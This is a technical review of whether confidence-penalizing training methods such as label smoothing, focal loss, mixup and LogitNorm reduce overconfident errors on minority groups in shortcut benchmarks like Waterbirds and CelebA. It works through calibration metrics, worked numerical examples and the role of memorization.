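# Does confidence-penalizing training reduce overconfidence on minority-group errors?

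## Confident errors on minority groups and how to measure them

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Ideally, confidence matches the chance that the prediction is right, but in modern neural networks it tends to be too high. Training methods such as label smoothing, focal loss, mixup, entropy penalties and logit normalization lower confidence, and they usually bring its average closer to average accuracy.

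Averages can hide the errors a classifier makes when it relies on a shortcut. A shortcut, also called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data without determining it, as a water background does for waterbirds. The feature that does determine the label, here the bird itself, is called the core feature. When a waterbird appears in a forest, the background predicts the wrong class, and a classifier that relies on it will misclassify the image, perhaps with high confidence. It is an open question whether confidence-penalizing training lowers confidence on these errors in particular or on all predictions alike.

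### Two datasets with a known shortcut

Much of the research uses two image datasets in the versions from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The first, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of one photograph collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds are ocean and natural lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training birds in each class appear on the matching background.

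A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut attribute. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two labels, landbird and waterbird, and two backgrounds, land and water. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. In the minority groups, the background is one that usually appears with the other label. These groups contain 184 images of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land.

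In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond, and a model can use gender as a shortcut. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (less than 1%) show blond men. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that non-blond women make up 44%, non-blond men 41%, and blond women 14%.

Standard training minimizes average cross-entropy on one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class. Papers call this empirical risk minimization (ERM). Sagawa and colleagues used it to reach average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 60.0% and 41.1%. The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training images in every group. A single-seed run in *Perturbation Sensitivity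 at Convergence* (2026) gave a similar worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 57.3%.

An average accuracy or calibration figure for Waterbirds means little unless the reader knows which mix of groups it averages over. Minority images make up 5% of the training set but half of the test set. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists 642 waterbirds on land and 2,255 landbirds on water among the 5,794 test images. The 97.3% above refers to the training mix.

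### Why a minority error can be confident

Low accuracy on a group does not by itself imply high confidence in the errors. If a network misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land, its confidence in those predictions could be 0.51 or 0.99, though there are good reasons to expect it to be closer to 0.99.

One comes from Bayes' rule. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the probability of a label $y$, given an image with core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and shortcut attribute $a$, into three factors:

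$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor exceeds one whenever attribute and label are positively associated in the training data, so the attribute raises the predicted probability of its usual label. For example, a classifier that reads only the background and has learned the training frequencies perfectly predicts "landbird" with probability 3,498/3,554, or 98.4%, for any picture with a land background. This classifier is perfectly calibrated on the training mix, yet it gets every waterbird on land wrong at 98.4% confidence and every landbird on water wrong at 85.2%. The second figure is lower because the labels are less imbalanced among water images. A model can therefore make confident minority errors even when it is well calibrated on average.

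In real networks, the bird also affects the prediction, and the core-feature factor counteracts the shortcut by an amount that depends on what the network has learned. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that large networks can reach zero training error by using the shortcut for the majority and memorizing the few minority images that contradict it. Memorizing those images does not help with new ones. On CelebA, even with a loss that gave minority groups extra weight, worst-group test error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. In a simulation, replacing the shortcut features with noise stopped large models from doing worse on the minority, which is fairly direct evidence that the shortcut was the cause.

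The cross-entropy loss adds to this because once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If that confidence comes partly from the background, the network will carry it over to a new image of a waterbird in a forest. Data augmentation may contribute too. Krothapalli and Abbott (2020) observe in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that random cropping sometimes removes the object altogether but leaves the label as "dog", with a target probability of 1, or about 0.9 under label smoothing. Both targets reward the network for being confident about an image that shows only background.

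These arguments suggest that models are likely to make confident errors on minority groups. However, we can't determine how confident those errors are from the arguments or from the accuracy figures for Waterbirds and CelebA.

### What each metric can show

The most common metric is expected calibration error, or ECE. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made at confidence 0.8, exactly 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. To estimate the departure from this ideal, Guo and colleagues sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and average the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence:

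$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, without separating the groups within each bin. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023), ordinary softmax confidence had a fairly low ECE of 3.4 points, at 96.8% accuracy, on Waterbirds images with the same mix of groups as the training data. But the minority makes up only 5% of that mix, so even if the model were overconfident by 50 points on it, this would add at most 2.5 points to the ECE.

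*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) explains why a calibrated classifier can still misjudge the risk for subgroups. If it assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of patients and 60% of them have cancer, the rate could still be 100% in one half of the set and 20% in the other. The expected loss of a probabilistic classifier splits into a calibration loss, an irreducible loss from randomness in the labels, and a "grouping loss" from cases that share a confidence score but differ in their true probabilities. ECE addresses only the calibration part.

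An obvious remedy is to compute ECE separately for each group (group-wise ECE). *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, summarizes the disparity as the worst subgroup's ECE minus the pooled ECE. Its test frames came from only 70 people, so resampling single frames would have badly understated the uncertainty in such figures. Small numbers are also a problem in Waterbirds, whose validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. At 60% accuracy, about 53 of them are errors, which is few to divide among 15 bins. Because ECE takes absolute values, noise in small bins shows up as miscalibration.

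*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) defines a group's overconfidence as its mean confidence minus its accuracy. This measure is simpler than ECE because it needs no bins, and unlike ECE, its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. However, overconfidence in one part of the group can offset underconfidence in another, and the gap can shrink because accuracy rose while confidence on the remaining errors stayed the same.

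Mean confidence on errors is a model's average confidence on the examples it gets wrong. It is the most direct measure of overconfidence on errors, but it has to be compared with confidence on correct answers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reported it for three image datasets: 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 66% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The errors on CIFAR-100 had the lowest mean confidence but were also the hardest to tell from correct answers.

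That second fact comes from the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for finding errors, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly from correct answers. The values for the three datasets were 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so, as *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) notes, no order-preserving change to the scores can alter it. It therefore does not measure the level of confidence. For example, if every error had a confidence of 0.98 and every correct answer 0.99, AUROC would be 1.

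Worst-group accuracy, the standard metric on these benchmarks, does not measure confidence, and it can worsen while average calibration improves. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving ECE well beyond the level that gave the best accuracy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that a very strong version of the same penalty cut the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 60.0% to 21.3%. The datasets and penalty strengths differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to infer one metric from the other.

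Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so any metric that counts errors may count a confident, correct prediction on a mislabelled bird as an error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of the dataset with corrected labels.

### Temperature scaling and uniform shrinkage

Temperature scaling can lower a network's confidence without retraining it. The method divides all the logits of a finished network by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Practitioners choose $T$ on held-out data. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, but the largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ECE, the usual measure of calibration, from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 9.19%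 to 1.85% on a task with 200 bird species.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the prediction on every input. They also show that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. It applies the same rule to every logit vector, without information about groups or backgrounds.

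With two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, confidence after scaling is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit. A larger gap gives higher confidence at any temperature, so the order of the images never changes. This is uniform shrinkage: a fall in confidence that follows one rule for all inputs and leaves their order of confidence intact. An error-specific reduction is a fall that is larger on errors than on correct answers, so that errors become easier to pick out.

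Uniform shrinkage, such as temperature scaling, lowers some confidences by more points than others. At $T = 1.5$, a two-class confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.955, while 0.80 falls to 0.716. If errors start out less confident than correct answers, as they usually do, temperature scaling lowers their confidence more without making them any easier to detect. A larger drop on errors is therefore not enough to show an error-specific reduction.

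With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of predictions by confidence, because confidence depends on each runner-up's logit. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has higher confidence than the second at $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512) but lower confidence at $T = 3$ (0.411 against 0.428). Such swaps seem to matter little in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and they argue that finding errors requires scores that reorder predictions.

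### A worked example

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, 900 belong to majority groups and 100 to minority groups. A classifier gets 97% of the majority images and 40% of the minority images right, and makes every prediction at confidence 0.99. Its overall accuracy is (873 + 40) / 1,000 = 91.3%, so its ECE is 99.0 − 91.3 = 7.7 points. Of its 87 errors, 60 are on minority images.

Lowering every confidence to 0.913, which takes a temperature of about 1.95 with two classes, makes confidence equal overall accuracy and brings ECE to zero. The model is still overconfident by 51.3 points on the minority group, down from 59. On the majority group, it goes from 2 points overconfident to 5.7 points underconfident, so the two gaps cancel in the average. Errors are as hard to find as before because all images still share one confidence value.

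Suppose instead that a change in training lowers the model's confidence to 0.60 on minority images, whether its predictions are right or wrong, and leaves its confidence on majority images at 0.99.

| Quantity | Before | All at 0.913 | Minority at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (points) | 7.7 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Majority confidence minus accuracy (points) | +2.0 | −5.7 | +2.0 |
| Minority confidence minus accuracy (points) | +59.0 | +51.3 | +20.0 |
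| Mean confidence on minority errors | 0.99 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence on correct majority answers | 0.99 | 0.913 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, all correct answers against all errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, correct majority answers against minority errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC within the minority group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Uniform shrinkage does much better on ECE but worse on every measure that concerns minority errors. The size-weighted average of the two groups' absolute gaps even makes it look harmful, rising from 7.7 to 10.3 points. The last row adds a caveat to the right-hand column. A classifier can learn to assign low confidence to an unusual combination of bird and background, yet its confidence may still not separate right answers from wrong ones within that combination. A pooled AUROC of 0.82 would hide this failure.

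No temperature can fix the middle column because of what Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss. With two classes, images that have the same confidence before temperature scaling also have the same confidence after it, so groups with 97% and 40% accuracy that shared a confidence value still share one.

Such opposite errors also occur in real systems. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) describes classifiers for graph-structured data whose confidence was too low overall. Standard calibration methods improved the overall fit by raising confidence, but they also raised it for subgroups that were already overconfident, making their miscalibration worse.

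### The measurements that would answer the question

A test of confidence-penalizing training needs three measurements on the same test images before and after the training change: mean confidence on minority errors, mean confidence on correct majority answers, and the AUROC between those two sets. The AUROC within the minority group and the accuracy of each group are also useful, the latter because retraining, unlike temperature scaling, changes which images the model misclassifies. If the new model corrects only the low-confidence errors, mean confidence on errors rises even though no prediction has got worse. Comparing the two models' confidence on images that both misclassify avoids this problem.

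The choice of baseline matters as much. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling as a control, to remove overall differences in confidence that can obscure other trends between models. The same control can be used here by setting a standard model's temperature so that its average confidence drops to that of the specially trained model. If the two models then have equal confidence on minority errors and equal AUROC, the special training has achieved only what temperature scaling could have done after standard training. If the specially trained model has lower confidence on minority errors than the scaled baseline, and a higher AUROC for separating those errors from correct majority answers, that would be evidence that the training reduces confidence specifically on errors. If its AUROC is lower, minority errors have become harder to find, even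 if the ECE is good.

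## What each training method does to confidence

Confidence-penalizing methods change either the training loss or the training images and labels. One way to compare them is by the best-fitting confidence, the probability that minimizes the average loss. Under cross-entropy, the best-fitting confidence is the true frequency of the label among images that the network cannot distinguish. For an image whose label is certain, it is 1, which the softmax can approach only by making the gap between the logits ever larger. For a classifier that uses only the backgrounds in Waterbirds, it is 0.984 on land and 0.852 on water, as calculated above.

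In the formulas below, $K$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$, $y$ is the true class, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the logit of the true class and the logits of the other classes. None of the methods uses group labels. The losses depend only on the class label and the logits, so they don't distinguish a waterbird in a forest from a more typical waterbird with the same logits.

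### Label smoothing, the entropy penalty and the logit penalty

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a softer target. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, give the target for class $k$ as

$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. Cross-entropy against these targets is lowest when the model's probabilities equal them, which takes a logit gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. A larger gap makes the loss go up again. Müller and colleagues describe the effect as pushing the gap toward a constant that depends on $\alpha$, whereas one-hot labels typically leave the correct logit much larger than the rest. The constant also depends on the number of classes: at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 4.51 for ten classes and 9.10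 for a thousand.

The entropy penalty, also called the confidence penalty, keeps the one-hot label and subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss. In the notation used here, the formula in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) is

$$L = -\log p_y - \eta\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-fitting confidence for an image whose label is certain satisfies $p_y\,\Delta = 1/\eta$. For $\eta = 0.1$, the gap $\Delta$ is about 10, and the confidence in a two-class problem is 0.99995. Lowering that confidence to 0.95 requires an $\eta$ of about 0.36. The same coefficient value therefore restrains confidence much less here than in label smoothing.

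The two penalties differ because they use opposite directions of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) uses the divergence to connect the two methods, and *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) derives the entropy penalty by swapping the arguments. Label smoothing weights each class equally when it penalizes the divergence of the model's prediction from the uniform distribution, and its penalty grows without limit as the logit gap widens. The entropy penalty weights each class by the model's own probability, so a class with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing. The penalty for complete certainty is therefore at most $\eta \ln K$, or $0.69\,\eta$ with two classes.

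An L2 penalty on logits adds $\lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$ to cross-entropy, where $z$ is the logit vector and $\lVert z \rVert$ is its length. With two classes and no uncertainty in the label, the best fit satisfies $\lambda\Delta = 1 - p_y$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits and $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the label. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.017$ gives the same 0.95 confidence and logit gap of 2.94 as label smoothing at 0.1.

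### Focal loss

Focal loss was originally a remedy for class imbalance, according to *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023). It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more probable:

$$L_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $\gamma$, images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly contribute very little.

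A lower bound ties focal loss to an entropy bonus. For $\gamma \geq 1$, Bernoulli's inequality says that $(1-p_y)^\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma p_y$, so

$$L_{\mathrm{focal}} \;\geq\; -\log p_y + \gamma\,p_y \log p_y \;\geq\; -\log p_y - \gamma\,H(p)$$

The last step holds because $-p_y \log p_y$ is one of the terms summed in the entropy, and none of those terms is negative. For a one-hot label, $-\log p_y$ equals the KL divergence between label and prediction, so focal loss is at least the KL divergence minus $\gamma$ times the entropy, which is the form given in *Calibration of Neural Networks*. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) interprets this as a trade-off between fitting the label and keeping the prediction uncertain.

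However, this relationship is only a bound, and focal loss differs from the entropy penalty when the label is certain. Focal loss then keeps falling all the way to $p_y = 1$, so the best-fitting confidence is still 1, but it changes how strongly training pushes the network there. At $\gamma = 3$ and $p_y = 0.95$, the gradient is about one two-thousandth of the cross-entropy gradient. On a badly misclassified image with $p_y = 0.1$, it is 1.3 times as large as under cross-entropy. A network trained for a limited time may therefore end up less confident than it would under cross-entropy, even though lowering its confidence in the correct label never reduces the loss.

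Focal loss lowers the best-fitting confidence only when the label is uncertain. For two classes, *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* finds numerically that the probability that minimizes the loss is closer to 0.5 than under cross-entropy.

### One rule for every image

We can apply these losses to the classifier that uses only the background. With label smoothing, the best-fitting probability for a true frequency $q$ is $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$. For the other losses, we can solve for it numerically. We set the strengths in the table to give 0.95 confidence on images whose label is certain, except for focal loss, where this is not possible.

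| Loss | Certain label | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.984 | 0.852 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.936 | 0.817 |
| Entropy penalty, η = 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.920 | 0.775 |
| L2 logit penalty, λ = 0.017 | 0.95 | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.908 | 0.728 |

This classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong, and the penalties lower its confidence in those errors from 0.984 under cross-entropy to between 0.908 and 0.938. Its confidence in landbirds on land, which it gets right, falls by the same amount because it uses only the background. It was perfectly calibrated on the training mix under cross-entropy, so every penalty makes it underconfident there.

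With two classes, the best-fitting confidence under each of the four penalized losses rises with the true frequency. These losses therefore shrink confidence uniformly. Lowering it specifically on errors would require something the calculation leaves out, such as a change in the features the network learns. Trained networks can also depart from the ideal fit in the unhelpful direction, because label smoothing's gradients act differently on correct and wrong predictions.

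### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. *Mixup Regularization for Region Proposal based Object Detectors* (2020) writes the blend of two examples $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ as

$$\tilde{x} = \mu x + (1-\mu)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \mu y + (1-\mu)y'$$

The mixing weight $\mu$ (sometimes written $\lambda$) is between 0 and 1. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) analyzes a version that draws $\mu$ from a Beta distribution. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the loss on a blended image is $\mu$ times the loss for the first label plus $1-\mu$ times the loss for the second. If the blend is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird, the loss is lowest when the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.7.

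Mixup affects confidence on ordinary, unblended images less directly. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to standard training on a modified dataset, in which inputs and labels both shrink toward their averages and receive random perturbations. Shrinking the labels is a form of label smoothing and raises the entropy of the predictions. But the average label in Waterbirds is 77% landbird, so if labels move a tenth of the way toward the average, the target for a landbird becomes 0.977 and the target for a waterbird 0.923. The training inputs also shrink, so an unmodified test image lies further from the average than the images the network trained on, and the network's confidence on it depends on how the network extrapolates. For linear regression, *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* finds that adding mixed samples shrinks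 the training data relative to the penalty on the weights, which strengthens the regularization.

This blending probably does little to weaken the shortcut in Waterbirds. About 95% of the training images belong to majority groups, so in about 90% of random pairs both images do. In those pairs, the blended background predicts the blended label just as well as the blended bird does. The background gives no information about the mixing weight when a waterbird on land is blended with a landbird on land, but the training set contains very few waterbirds on land.

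### LogitNorm

LogitNorm takes the length of the logit vector out of the loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, wanted to remove the incentive that cross-entropy gives a network to keep raising its confidence on correctly classified images. They report that simply adding a constraint on the length as a penalty term did not work well. Their loss instead divides the logits $z$ by their length before the softmax:

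$$L_{\mathrm{LN}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the scale. Wei and colleagues point out that the formula is equivalent to using a temperature, $\tau\lVert z \rVert$, that varies by input. They also prove that the loss can't fall below $\log(1 + (K-1)e^{-2/\tau})$. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, this minimum is about 0.80, so the true class can't get a probability above 0.45. Such a high minimum makes training difficult. Their default for CIFAR-10 is $\tau = 0.04$, at which the minimum is practically zero.

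At that setting, LogitNorm allows the normalized training predictions to be almost completely certain. It differs from label smoothing because Wei and colleagues calculate test-time confidence from the original logits, without the division. Multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change the LogitNorm loss, so the network can't reduce the loss by scaling them up. In one illustration, a network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 both to an image from its own dataset and to one from a different dataset. After LogitNorm training, the values were 0.66 and 0.14. That is promising for detecting unfamiliar images, which is the method's purpose. But a waterbird in a forest isn't unfamiliar in this sense, because its class is one of the two in the training data, and both the bird and the forest resemble training images.

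With only two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, LogitNorm behaves peculiarly. If the two logits sum to zero, we can write them as $(a, -a)$. The length of the vector is $\sqrt{2}\,|a|$, so the normalized gap is

$$\frac{a - (-a)}{\tau \sqrt{2}\,|a|} = \pm\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\tau}$$

The value of $a$ cancels, leaving only its sign. Every input therefore has a normalized gap of the same size, whether an easy landbird in a bamboo forest or a misclassified waterbird. The loss can take only two values, one for correct answers and one for errors, so it has no gradient that could distinguish a narrow decision from a clear one.

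The logits need not sum to zero. For example, the logits (3, 1) and (3, −1) have normalized gaps of $0.63/\tau$ and $1.26/\tau$. But the loss on a correctly classified image is lowest when the sum is zero, so training pushes the logits toward the degenerate case. The original logits can still give different confidences at test time, since $a$ varies from image to image, but the LogitNorm loss does not control that variation. Results for LogitNorm with ten or a hundred classes may therefore not carry over to the standard two-class benchmarks.

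### Memorized minority images

The largest theoretical obstacle for all of these methods is that the penalties act on predictions for training images, where a large network may make almost no errors. This was the case for the standard-trained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Once a network has memorized a training image of a waterbird on land, it classifies that image correctly and confidently, and label smoothing pulls its confidence toward 0.95, as it does for every other image. The errors that the penalty would have to make less confident appear only at test time.

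This pattern is common when the minority is very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained nine image classifiers from scratch with standard training, on tasks with a known shortcut. These included recognizing smiles when a watermark's opacity predicted the label, and detecting cancer in tissue images when a hospital's color cast predicted it. In eight of the nine training sets, each minority group had 8 of the 800 images. Seven of the networks reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but their worst-group accuracy on the test set was between 1.0% and 42.1%.

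The two exceptions were a second version of the smile task and a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles. Worst-group accuracy was 12.5% in training and 7.3% at test on that version of the smile task, and 49.4% and 48.1% on the follicle images. In both cases, a penalty would have had many minority-group training errors to act on. The follicle data contained a real shortcut, the size of the follicle, and its smallest group had 93 training images. Eight images are easy to memorize, so the study probably overstates how often networks fit their minority groups in larger datasets. But large networks also fit the much bigger minority group in CelebA. Delzer and Bender measured accuracy by group, not confidence, and did not test any confidence penalties.

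Another experiment illustrates how little a network can learn from images it has memorized. After standard training, only the final layer was retrained, on a subset of the training data with equal numbers from each group. In most cases the network already classified the whole subset correctly, so the loss was close to zero and there was little to correct. In one version of the smile task, worst-group test accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 1.5%. On the follicle data, where the network started with 81.6% accuracy on the balanced subset, worst-group test accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. But the follicle subset was also much larger, at 372 images instead of 32, and accuracy improved substantially on a few of the memorized datasets, so memorization is only part of the explanation.

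*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) explains how memorization lets a network keep relying on a shortcut. In the paper's simplified model, the network learns the shortcut first because this feature has the larger magnitude, and it soon classifies the majority almost perfectly. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the minority. If the network cannot memorize individual examples, it can lower that loss only by relying more on the core feature, and it ends up classifying new minority examples correctly. With memorization, it can instead fit the minority examples one by one and keep the shortcut.

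Sagawa and colleagues offer a possible reason a network would take the loophole. In their 2020 work on overparameterization, they argue that large models tend toward solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. If the core features are noisy, a model that relies on them has to memorize many images they don't explain, while one that relies on a strong shortcut has to memorize only the minority. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut informative enough. With equal group sizes, they did better. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a small model that still misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. The lowest among models with zero training error was 42.4%. These models used a loss that gave minority groups extra weight, so the figures do not describe standard training.

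*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorization to a small set of neurons. Interfering with them substantially lowered training accuracy on minority groups but barely affected it on the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) switched off the neurons most critical to individual images of blond men, a minority group. Worst-group accuracy on the test set rose in about 75% of cases, which would be hard to explain if those neurons encoded what blond men have in common. Both experiments measured accuracy, not how confident the errors were.

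Focal loss may not avoid the problem. It gives more weight to difficult images, which include minority images early in training, but the extra weight disappears once the network has memorized them. The formula doesn't determine whether the network uses the early period to learn the core feature or to memorize faster.

Penalties can still affect test errors, because the function a network learns on its training images also determines its confidence elsewhere. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, trained a small network on points in a plane from three classes. With one-hot labels, the network was highly confident almost everywhere, even far from the training points, whereas label smoothing of 0.05 limited high confidence to the area near them. Müller and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing. Its internal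 representations of training images formed a very tight cluster for each class, but those of validation images spread out toward the center, covering the full range of confidences.

If minority test images landed in these less confident regions, smoothing would lower confidence on them more than on majority images. Distance from the training data is easy to see in the plane, but in an image classifier it depends on the features the network uses. A network that relies mainly on the background will place a new image of a waterbird in a forest close to thousands of training images of landbirds in forests. The more a network relies on this shortcut, the less reason there is to expect smoothing to lower its confidence on unusual images.

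### A two-class example

A finding about Waterbirds lets us put rough numbers on this. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) compared a standard-trained network's logits on each full test image, on the bird against plain grey, and on the background alone. The logits for the bird and the background added up to close to the logit for the full image. They call this logit additivity and take it to mean that the network processes bird and background almost independently and adds up the results in its last layer. The network still made substantial use of the bird, since worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the full images and 93.7% on birds against grey.

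Suppose the gap between the two logits is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part. On majority images, both parts favor the correct class. On minority images, the shortcut part favors the wrong class, and the network errs if the shortcut part is larger than the core part.

Label smoothing of 0.1 sets the logit gap on majority images at 2.94. Suppose the shortcut contributes 2.0 of this and the core feature 0.94. On a minority test image, the gap is then 2.0 − 0.94 = 1.06 in favor of the wrong class, which the network predicts with a confidence of 0.74. If a standard-trained network has the same proportions but logits four times as large, the gap is 4.24 and the confidence is 0.986. Smoothing has lowered confidence by 24 points on the error and by only 5 on correct majority answers. Dividing the standard network's logits by a temperature of 4 gives exactly the same numbers, so the larger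 drop on the error does not show that smoothing targets errors.

The result also depends heavily on how much the shortcut and the core feature each contribute to the gap. If the shortcut contributes 2.8 and the core feature 0.14, majority images still have the required gap of 2.94. Minority images have a gap of 2.66 toward the wrong class, so the smoothed network misclassifies them with a confidence of 0.93, almost as high as on its correct answers.

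| Network | Shortcut part | Core part | Confidence on correct majority answers | Confidence on minority errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, moderate shortcut | 8.0 | 3.76 | >0.999 | 0.986 |
| Smoothed, moderate shortcut | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Standard, strong shortcut | 11.2 | 0.56 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| Smoothed, strong shortcut | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The same sum can include memorization. In the smoothed network with the moderate shortcut, a minority training image needs a gap of 2.94 toward the correct class, but bird and background together give 1.06 toward the wrong one. The network has to make up the 4.0 difference by memorizing something specific to that image. Once it does, the image has the same confidence and loss as any majority image, so label smoothing no longer pushes the network to change how it weighs bird and background. A new waterbird in a forest lacks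 the extra 4.0, so the network misclassifies it.

All of this assumes that the penalty leaves the shares of core and shortcut unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues showed additivity only for standard training, and a penalty could change what the network learns as well as the size of its logits. For example, if smoothing changed the shortcut's contribution to the logit to 1.6 and the core feature's to 1.34, confidence would still be 0.95 on majority images but would drop to 0.56 on minority errors. Applying a single temperature to either standard network in the table could not produce both values. In this example, any reduction specific to errors has to come from such a shift in shares, and experiments would have to show whether penalties cause one.

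## Calibration and error detection on ordinary image data

Researchers can test whether a confidence penalty does more than shrink confidence uniformly by comparing the same network trained with and without it. The most thorough such comparisons use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and test the networks on new images of the same kind. None of these datasets labels shortcuts or minority groups, so the comparisons cover errors in general.

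### Average calibration

Label smoothing became known as a calibration method through 2019 experiments by Müller and colleagues, in which it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) and hardly changed accuracy. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, smoothing of 0.05 cut ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%. On ImageNet, smoothing of 0.1 cut it from 7.1% to 3.5%, although the researchers had not tuned the strength much.

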